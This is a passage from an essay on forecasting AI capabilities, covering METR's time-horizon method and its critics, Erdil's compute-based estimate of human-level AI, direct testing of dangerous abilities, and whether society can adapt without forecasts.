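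How much a failure should change a forecast also depends on whether it persists on fresh examples as models grow. A famous question, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", soon stops being useful evidence, and a low score on a new test may only mean that developers haven't worked on it yet. But if several generations of models improve at nearly everything else and barely at one kind of task, the obstacle is more likely to be deep.

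In a podcast conversation from early 2025, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, discussed a failure that seemed to meet these conditions. Erdil thought it would take about 30 years for AI to be able to do every job a person could do remotely. He said that in five years models had gone from worse than almost any human programmer to among the best in programming contests, but had improved much less at carrying out a plan and adapting it as circumstances changed. Claude took about 72 hours to get out of an early cave in a Pokémon game, although it could have told a stuck player what to do. Barnett had similar trouble with an AI agent that went round in circles on ordinary web pages.

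This was a much better argument than one about dishwashers, because most remote jobs involve carrying out plans and the weakness had outlasted several generations of models. It looks less persuasive now, because the weakness turned out to be much less stable than five years of slow progress suggested. Within two years, models could complete long software projects that require many steps and corrections. They still fall short on messier work, as Epoch's tests on its own staff's tasks show, so Erdil may yet be right about remote jobs in general.

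### METR's time horizons

The best-known alternative to picking a single task is METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete, in terms of how long the task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can score. The original 170 took people between one second and 30 hours. Picking out a particular type of file from four names takes a person three seconds, for example, and making a trading program run 30 times as fast takes eight hours.
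2. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks. METR averages the times of those who succeed, and estimates the time when it has no successful attempt to use.
3. A model attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve gives the chance of success as σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where h is the model's horizon, t is the time a person needs for the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). When t equals h, the chance is 50%. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and it averaged roughly 0.6 on METR's tasks. At that value, a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed at 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It should reach 80% on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its horizon.

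METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every two-hour task. Nor does it mean that the model can work alone for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person can do in that time.

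Human working time leaves out a lot about individual tasks, but it accounts for most of the variation in success on METR's software tasks. It has also made progress easier to follow. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. This counts against concluding from Moravec's paradox that human difficulty is unrelated to machine difficulty, at least within software.

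It works less well elsewhere. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same idea to existing tests in other fields:

| Field | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | Horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, growing at a similar rate |
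| Tesla's self-driving software | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Length of the video barely predicts success |
| Freelance programming jobs | Price of the job doesn't predict one model's success |

The second row shows how an everyday failure can mislead. In early 2025, models that could often complete an hour or two of programming had trouble with a minute or two of clicking. Someone who judged AI in general by its clicking would have badly underestimated its programming. METR thought clicking was about two years behind programming, partly because models often clicked in the wrong place.

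Forecasts based on the software trend have done much better than the 2016 survey did on mathematics, although they looked ahead only months instead of decades. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra extended the trend and predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

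If a working week is 40 hours, Cotra was off by a factor of 1.7, or less than three months at that rate of doubling. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Its older tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The update by Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks.

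Several people have questioned the method. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

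*How to game the METR plot* makes the deeper objection that the steady trend follows almost automatically from the shape of the curve once a new model solves an extra task or two. This is a good reason not to infer much from how straight the line is, especially since developers try to improve their models at tasks like METR's. But whether a model can solve an eight-hour task doesn't depend on the curve, and models now solve far longer tasks than they did in 2019.

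The most serious doubt is about how closely the tasks resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates derived from METR's chart with new data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The estimated length of task that AI can complete with an 80% chance of success was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. By September, OpenAI's figure was only about 12 minutes.

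Part of this gap may come from whose working time is measured. When METR tried its method on its own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. METR's horizons are mostly based on people without that familiarity with the work. If OpenAI's figures reflect insiders' time, 12 minutes of their work might correspond to one to three and a half hours for an outsider. That would still leave a gap, and Naam is right that messy work should be measured separately. On METR's task of designing AI tests, recent models such as Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends in work like this to remain difficult to establish.

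### Extrapolating, or starting from resources

A trend can only describe tasks that AI can already do at least sometimes. In March 2025 no robot had a useful success rate at general housework, so there was no trend to extend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that for such tasks forecasters should instead ask what resources the human brain needs and when AI developers will match them.

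Erdil shows that extrapolation can go badly wrong when new abilities appear. In 2013 the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers could do only what programmers could specify in advance, and deep learning soon proved them wrong. In 2016 Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions, all of which seemed central nine years later.

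The economist Daron Acemoglu made a similar forecast in 2024. He estimated that language models could affect 20% of work, that automation would be worthwhile for 23% of that, and that it would cut costs there by about 15%. Multiplying the three gives a gain of 0.7% over ten years. Erdil accepts this as a fair estimate for slightly better versions of the same models, but thinks it leaves out everything that AI will learn to do in the meantime.

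His own estimate builds on the comparison with the brain that he used to explain Moravec's paradox. Developers already have as much computing power, and for most tasks as much data, as a person uses to learn. What they lack is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, so he estimates how soon they might find one:

1. Evolution found such an algorithm using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, while people had used perhaps 10³⁰ on AI so far.
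2. Suppose the amount needed to find one is equally likely to be at any power of ten between those two figures. There are 15 powers of ten between them.
3. If computing for AI grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the 15, which gives a 20% chance.

Erdil halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong. Erdil then says the real chance is significantly higher, since developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing power.

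The calculation is useful mainly because it shows that a score of zero on some task doesn't make human-level AI by 2030 very unlikely. The percentage depends heavily on how much computing evolution needed. If it was only 10⁴⁰ operations, the 20% becomes 30%, and nobody knows which figure is closer. The calculation also doesn't predict when a particular danger will arrive. To predict that, Erdil compares how much data AI has for a task with how good people's algorithms for it are, which led him to expect early progress in science.

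The two methods conflict less than they seem to. Erdil grants that extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting the pace of progress on tasks AI can already do tolerably well. Hacking, persuasion and AI research are now in that group, so for these abilities a trend is a better guide than comparisons with the brain or failures at household chores. Using robots to keep a power grid running without people is not yet in that group, and a long record of failure at it is weak evidence about when robots will succeed.

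### Testing the dangerous ability

If we can test a dangerous ability directly, we don't need to guess how it relates to housework. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR relied mainly on one demanding task that involved training a language model quickly, and on answers from Anthropic's staff. It was uncertain, but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

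A failure on a direct test is strong evidence that AI doesn't have the ability yet, but it can be weak evidence about whether AI will have it next year. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never turned Firefox flaws into working attacks, but just two months later, Mythos Preview often did. Direct tests give little warning of such changes unless testers repeat them often and include easier versions on which scores can rise gradually.

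In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that independent organisations keep testing models on questions that developers haven't seen, because leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years. They also want governments to decide in advance which results would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself. With a horizon of one working week in November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI could reach two weeks by the spring of 2027, although only with a 50% success rate and on well-specified tasks.

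### Adapting instead of predicting

Narayanan doubts that society needs forecasts of this kind. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* he argues that people want to predict breakthroughs because they assume the effects will follow quickly, but that even major inventions spread slowly. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. Waymo's project had been testing cars on public roads for more than 15 years, and there was little reason to doubt the technology would eventually work. Governments could have used that time to plan how to compensate drivers who would lose their jobs, but some politicians now want to ban the cars instead.

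This argument is persuasive for jobs. A government that sees driverless taxis spreading through one city can still help drivers in the next, without having predicted the year the cars would work. Responding this way also avoids the errors that optimists and pessimists made about driving.

The argument is much weaker for misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for others to adopt the technology. The group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 did so while most companies were still working out what to do with AI. Slow adoption can even increase the risk if hospitals and power companies take years to improve their defences while attackers start using a new model immediately. AI research is another exception, since an AI company can use its own models to speed up its work before any customer has them.

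Sarma and colleagues similarly think that policies for workers can respond to observed economic effects, such as lost jobs, but that safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do and whether that weakens existing protections. If those measures waited for observed effects, the first clear sign of a problem might be the harm itself.

Narayanan could reply that many protections don't require a forecast either. Fixing software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA are worthwhile whether a dangerous model arrives in one year or ten, which is a good reason to start with those measures. But hospital managers have limited budgets, and replacing old computer systems takes years, so how much they spend and what they postpone still depend on how soon they expect to need the protection.
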